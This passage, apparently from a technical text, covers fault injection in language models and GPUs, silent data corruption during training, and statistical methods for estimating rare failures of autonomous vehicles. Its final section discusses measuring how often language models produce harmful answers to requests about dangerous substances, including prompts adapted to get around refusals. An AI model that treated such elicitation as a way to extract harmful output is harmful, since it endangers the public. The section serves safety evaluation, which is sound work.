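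The effect depends on when the fault occurs. A language model first reads the prompt, then produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On yes-or-no questions, average accuracy fell from 83.71 to 79.47 percent when the flip changed an activation while the model was producing the first token. Accuracy did not fall when the flip occurred later, because the first token had already given the answer. For writing code, the type of fault matters more. A flipped activation while the model was reading the prompt lowered accuracy from 42.43 to 40.18 percent, and a flipped weight lowered it to 38.23 percent. A flipped weight stays wrong for the whole answer, while a flipped activation affects later tokens only through what the model has stored or written.

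These drops in accuracy can understate how often a fault causes a failure, because a fault can also correct some wrong answers by accident. If a fault spoils 5 percent of answers and corrects 1 percent, accuracy falls by only 4 points. A team can estimate the probability that a fault causes a failure by comparing each answer with the one the model gives without the fault.

Chai and colleagues made this comparison by flipping bits in the registers that individual GPU instructions use, on six models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. They counted any changed token as a silent error. One flip caused a crash or a changed output in 21.7 percent of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6 percent. If each flip acted independently, eight would do so in 1 − (1 − 0.217)^8, or about 86 percent of runs, so there is little sign that the flips made each other's effects worse.

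At most bit positions, crashes greatly outnumbered silent errors. Many instructions calculate memory addresses, and a wrong address often crashes the program. LLMFI changes only weights and activations, so it would miss these crashes. A builder who relied on LLMFI alone could underestimate how often the shuttle's detector crashes.

The two studies also differ on which layers are most fragile. Huang and colleagues found the largest losses in the last three or four layers, where few calculations remain to correct an error. Chai and colleagues found that the first layer was the weakest layer in one of their models, but that the final component, which turns the model's calculations into a choice of token, was the most vulnerable part of every model. Protecting that component seems reasonable for most language models, but builders should measure the other layers on their own model.

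A small amount of damage to a model's weights may be more likely to go undetected than a large amount. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped weight bits at different rates. At low rates, most of the corrupted answers were fluent but contained faulty reasoning. At high rates, the models produced meaningless strings, which a reader would notice at once. When the models wrote code, their output changed abruptly from fluent to meaningless once the rate passed about one flipped bit in a billion.

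Wen and colleagues also found that some larger models deteriorated at lower error rates than smaller ones. This may be partly because the same error rate produces more faults in a larger model. At one flip per ten billion bits, a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has about 11 flipped bits, and one with 1.5 billion has two or three.

### Faults during training

Training a large model can occupy thousands of GPUs for months, so even rare faults become likely. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites the case of Google, where silent corruption disrupted the training of Gemini models every one to two weeks. Meta reported six such incidents in 54 days.

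In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) studied how a permanent defect in one of 16 GPUs affects training. They simulated defects in the chip's circuits, recorded how each one corrupted the results, and reproduced these patterns of corruption in 7,664 complete training runs of two small language models. Depending on the model and number format, 57 to 76 percent of runs ended with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) within 1 percent of the fault-free value.

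Tyagi and colleagues replayed only defects that had already escaped the chip's own checks, so the remaining 24 to 43 percent applies to silent faults, not to all chip defects. To estimate how often a defect spoils training, a builder would have to multiply this share by the rate of silent faults, which is lower than the rate of all faults. On the other hand, perplexity alone would class some harmful faults as masked, because some models with nearly normal perplexity did worse on tests of reading and reasoning.

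Defects that corrupted up to 1 percent of training steps had no measurable effect on perplexity, but those that corrupted 5 percent or more did. Even when a defect affected every step, the median run in the FP16 number format reached a perplexity of 28.58, against 28.54 without faults. But 5 percent of those runs ended at about 192 or worse, so a team that tested only a few defects could easily conclude that they are harmless.

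The results for the smaller model also show why no single number format can be called the safest. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, BF16 has 8 and 7, and FP8 has 8 bits in total. The shares below are percentages of runs.

| Format | Near-normal perplexity | Changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3 | 11.0 | 16.7 |
| BF16 | 66.8 | 6.3 | 26.9 |
| FP8 | 57.6 | 0.5 | 41.9 |

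Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient because its completed runs differ least from normal. Huang and colleagues, who studied models answering questions, rank FP16 above BF16, which agrees with the near-normal perplexity column. A training team might prefer FP8, since a crash wastes time but does not produce a damaged model. For a detector in a moving vehicle, a software crash may be as dangerous as a wrong answer.

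Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates gradients, the directions in which to adjust the weights. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into training on a single GPU. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect, and faults in the backward pass did far more damage than those in the forward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the weight gradients did little harm, partly because 16 GPUs averaged their gradients, which diluted each error. Altenbernd and colleagues warn, however, that one infinite gradient would make the whole average infinite, and that a common safeguard would then set every gradient to zero, discarding all the GPUs' work for that step.

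When Xia and colleagues flipped bits in different parts of the forward pass, some faults caused large spikes in the training loss that soon faded. Faults in the queries and keys, which determine how much weight the model gives each earlier word, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. Engineers who watch only for spikes would probably miss the query and key faults.

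### What detection and correction cost

The simplest protection is to do every calculation twice and compare the results, which doubles the computation. Correcting errors by majority vote requires three copies of each calculation. Most current research is on reducing this computation by repeating only part of the work.

Huang and colleagues had the model calculate its first token twice. This caught 82.20 percent of the harmful faults they injected before or during that token and lengthened the wait for it by 3.37 percent. Most of the missed faults had damaged the model's stored record of the prompt, so both calculations gave the same wrong token. Another method compares checksums before and after a matrix multiplication. It prevented 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy loss when applied to selected layers that account for about 31 percent of the multiplication work. The 31 percent comes from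 counting operations, so the actual delay could differ.

They also tried using 8-bit integers in the most fragile layers. On a set of science questions, this raised accuracy under faults from 81.76 to 83.01 percent but lowered fault-free accuracy from 85.20 to 84.39 percent. The change would therefore raise average accuracy only if a fault struck more than about 39 percent of answers. Faults on realistic hardware are rarer than that, so the change would lower average accuracy.

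Altenbernd and colleagues watch for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates during training and repeat any suspicious step. In their tests, this removed the measurable damage and added about 1 percent to training time. Each undetected fault had set training back by the equivalent of 30 to 40 steps, so on that measure the detector saves at least as much time as it takes if faults occur at least once every 3,000 to 4,000 steps. Real faults may be much rarer, though Altenbernd and colleagues expect each one to set training back further when many GPUs train together.

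Xia and colleagues found that the same detector took 11 to 12 percent extra time, compared with 1.65 to 6.76 percent for their own method. They processed far fewer examples per step, so a fixed overhead per step probably took up a larger share of the time. Builders should measure the extra time on their own training runs.

Both teams switched fault injection off while repeating a suspicious step. A permanently defective GPU might corrupt the repeat too, so the real benefit could be smaller. Large training runs often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, uses this second calculation to check the first without extra repetition.

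### Sensor faults, wrong labels and failed tool calls

The same four steps work for faults outside the processor. To imitate dirt on the lens, the shuttle's builders could cover part of each camera image and count how often the shuttle still stops in time. They should keep the covered part in the same place throughout an approach, because moving it at random from frame to frame would soon give the detector a clear view of the pedestrian and make dirt look less dangerous than it is.

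The builders can study label noise by planting wrong labels and retraining, as DeepCrime does. Suppose they train 20 detectors, each with a different random 1 percent of labels wrong, and 4 of them exceed the permitted miss rate. The estimated chance that this fault causes a failure is 20 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 6 to 44 percent. The result also applies only to random mistakes. If annotators consistently overlook people in wheelchairs, the errors all train the detector to miss the same people and may do much more harm.

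Testers can make an agent's tool time out, return nothing or return an old record. If the agent tries again and succeeds, the fault is masked. If it tells the user that the lookup failed, the fault is detected. If it answers confidently from the old record, the result is silently wrong. If it retries until its budget runs out, it has in effect crashed. Testing only time-outs would miss the silently wrong answer, which is the most worrying case, because an agent can at least tell from a time-out that something went wrong.

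An agent's results also vary from run to run without any fault. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by making their models always choose the most probable token, but many products do not choose tokens that way. Testers of those products need to run the agent repeatedly with and without the fault. If the agent fails 10 percent of tasks normally and 14 percent with a broken tool, the fault has added about 4 percentage points to the failure rate.

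### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

Many campaigns flip one random bit in one random value. Tung and colleagues checked how well this matches defects in a real chip design. They simulated a data-centre GPU at the logic-gate level, permanently fixing one signal at a time to 0 or 1 while the GPU ran 63 small test programs. The simulations took over three million hours of computing and produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption.

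The corrupted values differed from random single-bit flips. About half were zero. Among the ordinary bit flips, fewer than 40 percent changed only one bit, and exponent bits were the least affected. Infinite and undefined values, which many software checks test for, made up only 1.01 percent of the total. A single defect in the control circuits often corrupted 20 to 75 percent of the output of one GPU processing unit.

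The usual fault model can therefore overstate the damage, because it flips exponent bits too often, or understate it, because it changes only one value where a real defect may change thousands. The number of flipped bits also matters. One model's average accuracy was 63.97 percent when Huang and colleagues flipped one bit of a weight and 61.92 percent when they flipped two.

The gate-level simulation covers only permanent defects, and its test programs are much simpler than a neural network. Tung and colleagues attribute many of the zeros to calculations that never ran, which left the output memory unchanged. In a working model, that memory might hold old results instead of zeros.

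Whether a real defect causes errors also depends on what the chip is doing. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of defective GPUs at ByteDance, reports that chips that pass general stress tests often fail on particular training data. Its diagnostic system therefore replays the exact workload and data that led to the failure. Experiments on defective hardware are more realistic than fault injection, but researchers can't choose where the fault occurs or study defects they haven't yet found.

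In a rough calculation, the choice of fault model more than doubles the estimated probability of a silent error. Suppose flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number causes a silent error 24 percent of the time and flipping any other bit does so 0.5 percent of the time, figures similar to those of Chai and colleagues. If faults strike all 32 bits equally often, the overall probability is (24 + 31 × 0.5)/32, or about 1.2 percent. If they never strike the top exponent bit, it is 0.5 percent. A large fault-injection campaign that assumes all bits are struck equally often could therefore produce a narrow 95 percent interval around 1.2 percent that excludes the true value.

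Engineers can make their results more useful by reporting them separately for each class of fault, c:

P(failure | fault) = Σ P(c | fault) × P(failure | c)

The fault-injection campaign measures P(failure | c), the probability that a fault of class c causes a failure. The proportions of faults in each class, P(c | fault), have to come from chip simulations or from records of hardware that failed in use. When better records become available, engineers can update the overall estimate without repeating the injections, as long as the campaign included every class of fault that matters.

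## How is the probability of failure estimated from tests?

Fault injection shows how often a chosen fault causes a failure. Before releasing the shuttle, its builders also need to know how often it will fail from any cause, including faults that nobody has found. They can estimate this by running the shuttle through a sample of the situations it will meet and counting the failures.

The sample has to follow the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs in use. Let p(x) be the probability density of input x, and let I(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure per demand is:

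λ = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx

A demand is an occasion when the system has to do its job, such as an encounter with a pedestrian in the shuttle's path. The same detector can have a different λ in another town, because p(x) changes even if I(x) does not. Engineers often want a failure rate per hour instead. If r demands arrive per hour, the expected number of failures per hour is r × λ.

Testers need to count demands without relying on the system under test. If the shuttle's log records an encounter only when the detector reports a pedestrian, the log will omit the people the detector missed completely. False alarms are also hard to count. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a safety monitor that can overrule a vehicle's planned movement. If the monitor makes the vehicle brake and no accident follows,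 the braking may or may not have been necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what the vehicle would otherwise have done, and their answer depends on the model they use.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose the shuttle goes through n independent encounters, drawn from the operational profile, without missing anyone. If the true miss probability is λ, the chance of this result is (1 − λ)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of λ at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

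(1 − λ)^n = 0.05, so λ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 3,000 encounters without a failure, the upper limit on the probability of failure is about 1 in 1,000 per encounter. At 10 encounters an hour, the test takes 300 hours of driving. The shuttle numbers here are illustrative.

The calculation shows that a detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 would pass the test only about 5 percent of the time. If 100 teams each tested such a detector, about five would see no misses. This does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the miss probability is below 1 in 1,000.

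A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 630 after 3,000 encounters. To claim 1 in 1,000 with one miss, the team needs 4,744 encounters, and it should decide on that number in advance. If it plans for 3,000 and extends the test only after a miss, a detector that misses 1 in 1,000 has two chances to pass. It has a 5.0 percent chance of passing the first stage with no misses, and a 2.6 percent chance of missing once in that stage and never in the next 1,744 encounters. The total chance of accepting it is therefore 7.6 percent.

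A system can pass every random test and still have known failures. The truck that Warner and colleagues tested had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, which puts an upper limit of 0.15 percent on its probability of failure. But their searches found failures, so the true probability is above zero.

### How many miles would be enough?

Under the 3/n rule, demonstrating very low failure rates by testing alone is impractical. To support a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours, a system would have to run for three billion hours without failing. Driving day and night, one vehicle would need about 342,000 years and ten thousand vehicles would need about 34 years, with no changes to the software during that time.

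Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* calculates how far an autonomous fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles. This would take 100 vehicles about 12.5 years, driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles an hour.

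Estimating a death rate takes more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. An estimate accurate to within 20 percent requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human death rate, observing that many would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

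Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving cannot demonstrate safety from fatal crashes before vehicles go on sale. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles, driving at the same speed and for the same hours, would cover 275 million miles in 46 days. But a company with that many vehicles on the road has in effect already released them, and the public bears the risk while the company gathers the evidence.

### Adding what engineers already believe

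Builders usually have other evidence before the road test begins, such as simulations, proofs and experience with similar systems. In Bayesian inference, they use this evidence to form a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe about λ, and then update it with the test results. A test with no failures contains little information, so the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that assessors often choose this shape for mathematical convenience. The prior then contains assumptions that nobody can justify, which can make the conclusion dangerously optimistic.

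Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a confidence θ that the failure probability λ is no higher than an engineering goal g, and the lowest value λ could plausibly have. Many priors fit these statements, and the method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim that λ is at most b, where b is a weaker bound than g.

For a test without failures, this worst prior has a simple form. It puts probability θ exactly on g, because a system that barely meets the goal gets the least credit for passing. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, because among the systems that violate the claim, this one is the most likely to pass. After n passes, the confidence in the claim is at least:

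θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

If the shuttle's builders are already 90 percent confident that the miss probability is at most 1 in 100,000, they need only about 750 clear encounters without a miss to claim with 95 percent confidence that it is at most 1 in 1,000. If they start with only 10 percent confidence, they need about 5,200, which is more than the 3,000 that the simple bound requires.

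Zhao and colleagues give the corresponding figures for road deaths. Their goal is a vehicle a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the claim they want to support is that it is at least as safe as human drivers. With 90 percent prior confidence in the goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With 10 percent, 476 million are needed. "Confidence" has a different meaning in each method, but the comparison still shows how strongly the requirement depends on θ, the prior confidence in the goal. According to the formula, the Bayesian requirement equals 275 million miles when θ is about 49 percent. Prior evidence therefore reduces the required mileage only for someone who already thinks it at least about as likely as not that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers.

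Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and later turned out to be free of safety faults. They expect the strongest support to come from simple backup systems without machine learning, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal methods for questioning experts, but accept that the evidence may not determine a single correct value of θ. They advise repeating the calculation with each value that is defensible. For a new kind of learned system, there may be few similar systems, and the defensible range could easily run from 10 to 90 percent. The required mileage then varies by a factor of seven, and the road test cannot show which value of θ was right.

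The prior also means that no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stronger than g, because the assessor has specified nothing about failure probabilities below g. Failures during testing can also greatly increase the mileage needed. After 43 deaths, an assessor with 90 percent prior confidence would need 79 billion miles to claim a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers, compared with 6.4 billion for an assessor who began by treating all values of λ as equally likely.

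Salako and Muhammad found that the word "conservative" can mislead. The safety monitor they studied can fail in two ways, by intervening needlessly or by overlooking a danger. If it overlooks a danger after a long record without failures, an assessor who knows only that one failure occurred can regain 95 percent confidence in the monitor after enough further successes, but one who knows which kind of failure it was may never regain it. This happens if the assessor's prior evidence concerns only the total error rate, because that evidence allows for the possibility that an accurate monitor never makes this kind of error. If so, the failure proves that the monitor is not accurate enough.

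Confidence can recover if the assessor has reason to believe that even a good monitor occasionally makes each kind of error. In one scenario, recovery still takes about 10 trillion further successes, roughly a thousand times as many as when the assessor does not distinguish between kinds of error. Less detailed records therefore led to a more favourable assessment of the same monitor. The method guarantees the worst case only for the data and statistical model the assessor supplies.

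### Weighting small regions by how often they occur

A road test uses each encounter once, but testers can also examine what the model does with slight variations of each input. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine such local tests with the operational profile to estimate a classifier's probability of misclassification. Their method has four steps:

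1. Divide the input space into cells. Each cell must be smaller than the shortest distance between two data points with different labels, so that everything in one cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate the share sᵢ of inputs in use that will fall into cell i, by fitting a smooth distribution to the collected data.
3. Sample inputs within the cell and calculate the fraction λᵢ that the model gets wrong.
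4. Add up the results, giving each cell its weight: λ = Σ sᵢλᵢ.

Suppose there are three cells, which receive 70, 25 and 5 percent of the inputs, and the model's error rates in them are 0.1, 0.2 and 10 percent. Then λ = 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0062, or 0.62 percent. The rarest cell contributes most of that, so it is the best place to look for an improvement. An unweighted average of the three error rates would be 3.4 percent, which is too high because it treats the cells as equally common.

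Dong and colleagues first tried the method on a network that classifies points in a square. They divided the square into 62,500 cells and estimated a misclassification probability of 0.49 percent. This weighted estimate is higher than the unweighted average of 0.30 percent because the network's errors cluster near the border between the two classes, where many of the data points also lie.

This result calls for caution because the network got 1.80 percent of the ordinary test points wrong. If those points follow the operational profile, as the method assumes of its data, this error rate directly estimates the same quantity and is almost four times the method's estimate. Part of the gap may come from cells that contain no data. In each of these cells, the method treats the label that the network predicts most often as correct, so a cell that the network gets entirely wrong counts as entirely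 right.

The other problem is the published upper limit of 0.4899 percent, which is barely above the estimate. This limit matches the paper's formula only if the number listed as the variance is a standard deviation. If the number is a variance, the limit should be about 0.88 percent.

Images have too many dimensions for this procedure, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each image into a few numbers, estimate the operational profile from those numbers, and test only a random sample of cells. They applied this method to a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipes and other equipment. Adversarial training, in which the model also learns from deliberately altered images, lowered the model's estimated probability of misclassification.

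Dong and colleagues then tested adversarial training on a real ground robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. It reduced the detector's mean average precision (a score for detection quality) on ordinary images from 0.98 to about 0.81, a loss that a team measuring only robustness would have missed. They warn that so large a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the model less reliable overall.

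The method covers only whether the model names an object correctly. Dong and colleagues leave the object's location, the timing of the detection and the tracking of moving objects to future work.

### Sampling where failures are likely

Random simulation has the same weakness as road testing, since most runs are uneventful. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation, then corrects the estimated probability of failure to account for this.

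For example, suppose Z is a random number from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails whenever Z is above 4. The true probability of failure, λ, is about 3.2 in 100,000. With N random draws, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(Nλ), so an error of 10 percent requires Nλ = 100, or roughly 3 million draws. If each draw were a one-minute simulation, running them all on one computer would take about six years.

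Now draw from a bell curve centred on 4 instead. About half of the draws are failures, which is far too many, so each one has to count for less. The right weight is the ratio of the true density p to the density q that the tester sampled from:

w(x) = p(x)/q(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x)

The estimate is the average weight, with a weight of zero for every draw that is not a failure. It is right on average because the q in the weight cancels the q in the sampling:

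∫ over x > 4 of [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx = ∫ over x > 4 of p(x) dx = λ

Four draws might look like this:

| Draw | Failure? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | No | 0 |
| 4.1 | Yes | 0.000225 |
| 4.6 | Yes | 0.000030 |
| 5.3 | Yes | 0.000002 |

Their average is about 6.4 in 100,000, which is twice the true value but already the right order of magnitude. The variance of a single contribution is about 4.5λ², so only about 450 draws are needed for a relative error of 10 percent, which takes seven and a half hours at a minute per draw.

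The shortcut is risky if the system can fail in more than one way. Suppose it also fails when Z is below −4, which doubles the true probability of failure. A bell curve centred on 4 practically never produces such a value. The estimate therefore settles at half the true probability, and the calculated error looks small because the draws give consistent results. Similarly, a shuttle tester who concentrates on pedestrians in dark clothes might never sample the ones behind umbrellas.

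In the toy case the tester knows where the failures are, but in practice the program has to find them. The cross-entropy method starts with an easier event, such as Z above 2, fits a sampling distribution to the cases it finds, and repeats these steps for rarer events. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the estimate becomes less stable when failures lie in several separate regions.

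Subset simulation also approaches the failure in stages but multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(Z > 4) = P(Z > 2) × P(Z > 3 given Z > 2) × P(Z > 4 given Z > 3) ≈ 0.023 × 0.059 × 0.023

Each factor is large enough to estimate from a few thousand draws. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines this idea with importance sampling for systems that have several failure modes.

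If each simulation takes a lot of computation, a program can first fit a surrogate, a faster approximation of the simulator, and use it to select where to run the real one. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) takes this approach. It is safest to use the surrogate only to select runs, and the real simulator to determine whether each one is a failure. A poor surrogate then mostly wastes runs, although it can still cause the sampling to miss an entire failure region.

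Error estimates also need care, because the usual ones assume a large sample. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose guarantee holds for a finite number of draws. Such guarantees use results like Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded quantities is likely to be from its true mean. In the toy case, no weight exceeds exp(−8), and about 17,000 draws guarantee with 95 percent confidence that the estimate is at most 10 percent too low. That is many more than 450 but far fewer than 3 million. The guarantee depends on knowing the largest possible weight, which is harder to establish for a vehicle than for a bell curve.

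### What makes the estimate wrong

All these methods can produce a precise number that is wrong by a factor of ten or more, probably most often because the test doesn't match the operational profile. Suppose that only 60 of the shuttle's 3,000 clear encounters took place after dark, but 30 percent of encounters in service will. Sixty passes cannot rule out a night-time miss probability of 4.9 percent. Even if the detector never misses anyone by day, its overall miss probability could then be 0.3 × 4.9, or about 1.5 percent. This upper limit is about fifteen times the original one. The builders can reduce it by collecting more night encounters, provided they know that darkness matters. They cannot correct for a condition that nobody has thought of, as was once the case with umbrellas.

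Tests that resemble one another provide less information than the same number of independent tests. If the 3,000 encounters consist of 300 volunteers who each cross ten times, and the detector treats a given person the same way every time, the builders effectively have 300 tests. The upper limit on the probability of failure then rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) extend conservative Bayesian inference to such cases by letting the assessor state how confident they are that one test affects the next.

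In calculations by Salako and Muhammad, an assessor who was not certain that the tests were independent gained confidence at first as the number of tests without a failure grew. Beyond a certain number, the worst-case confidence fell and eventually approached zero. A very long run of successes may only mean that conditions stayed easy throughout.

Running more simulations cannot account for conditions that the simulator fails to reproduce. A million simulated encounters without a miss limit the miss probability to 3 in a million, but only for simulated encounters. If low sun blinds the camera in 1 of every 500 real encounters and the simulator cannot reproduce glare, the shuttle's real miss probability is at least 1 in 500. Dong and colleagues accept evidence from simulation only if the builders can justify the simulation's realism, cover enough scenarios and check it with some real-world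 tests.

Reusing a test to choose between models also invalidates the bound. Suppose the team tries 20 versions of the detector, each of which misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated. The chance that at least one version passes all 3,000 encounters by luck is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the team releases that version and reports its perfect score, the 95 percent limit no longer holds. To avoid this, the team can make all its choices first and then test the chosen version once, on encounters it did not use to make those choices.

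An estimated probability of failure applies only to the version that the team tested. Salako and Muhammad warn that without further assumptions, their results apply only between significant software updates. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence still counts after an update. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to claim that it is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further driving to support the same claim. If the assessor is 99 percent certain, it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80 percent it needs about 170 million.

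The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed when it had no track record. This is because the assessor began with 90 percent confidence that the old version met the engineering goal, but knows the new version only by comparison with the old one. A team could avoid this by gathering separate prior evidence for the new version. For a retrained network, that means repeating the verification that supported the original 90 percent.

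## How are rare failures of language models estimated?

A language model can answer the same prompt well on one occasion and badly on the next, because it usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution. Chance therefore enters twice: in which prompt a user sends, and in which answer the model gives. If p(x) is the probability of prompt x, the failure rate per query is the sum over all prompts:

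P(failure) = Σ p(x) × P(failure | x)

A model might have a failure rate of one in a million because it always fails on a prompt that makes up a millionth of its traffic. Testers would never find this failure by repeating other prompts, but anyone who discovers the prompt can cause it at will. Another model might have the same rate because it fails in about one in a million of its answers, whatever the prompt. A tester could find that failure by repeating any prompt often enough. Most estimation methods deal with either rare prompts or rare outputs, and a low estimate for one does not rule out a high estimate for the other.

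Rare failures matter because deployed models answer so many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day and fails on one in a million. It fails once a day on average, and the chance of at least one failure on any given day is about 63 percent. Ordinary tests are far too small to detect such a low failure rate. If a test of 1,000 queries finds no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 0.3 percent, or about 3,000 failures a day for this model.

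### Forecasting the worst prompt

Two prompts that both produce a harmless answer may differ greatly in how likely they were to produce a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this likelihood the elicitation probability. They measure it for every test prompt and use the highest values to forecast the maximum in a much larger set of prompts.

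Jones and colleagues base the forecast on extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). For many distributions, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

Under the same rule, if the probability is written as 10^(−k), each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies k by a constant. In this illustration, the tester has measured the first two rows, where k falls from 4 to 3, so the constant is 0.75.

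| Number of prompts | k | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.006 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 0.02 (forecast) |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts asking for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models from Anthropic, each before and after safety training. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

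A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it falsely reassures the developer. The method's forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to calculate from the model's token probabilities, but a harmful answer can take many other forms. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The forecasts' average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, though the probabilities in this test were probably much higher and so easier to forecast.

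The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test set. For a service with billions of queries a day, the linear trend would have to hold far beyond that range. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, which is false if users adapt their prompts to get around the model's refusals.

### Estimating what no sample contains

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a narrower problem in which they could find the right answer. They estimated how often a model would choose a particular token when given prompts from eight known distributions. The models always chose the most probable next token, so only the prompts were random.

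Wu and Hilton ran three very small models, with one, two and four layers, on about 4.3 billion random prompts for each distribution. They picked tokens whose true probability lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain random sampling would usually have missed them.

Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for prompts that made the model choose the token. Two others did not need to find any such prompts. The better of those two recorded the model's internal state just before its final step and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part, producing 4.3 billion artificial records from 65,536 real ones.

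Both importance-sampling methods were more accurate than both alternatives. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. A developer who doesn't know the failure rate would have no such values to fit the formula to, so the estimates would probably be less accurate in practice.

Importance sampling doesn't work if the search never finds a prompt that causes the failure, so methods that don't need such a prompt are still worth developing. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from the prompt. Nobody can feasibly find a prompt that produces a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work by searching a model's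 internal states instead of prompts, since text is hard to change in small steps.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

To study rare outputs, Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 undisguised harmful requests and used another model to judge the answers. They first generated one answer to each request by always choosing the most probable token, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

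| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling here too. They drew answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

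Suppose the original model gives a particular bad answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered copy gives it once in 5. A sample of 500 answers from the copy contains about 100 bad ones. Each is weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which is the correct rate. A sample of 500 answers from the original would usually contain no bad ones.

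In tests, this method matched the results of direct sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison provides little evidence of the method's accuracy for probabilities well below one in 10,000, because 10,000 direct samples are too few to measure them. Some published estimates are much lower, including one of 5 in a trillion.

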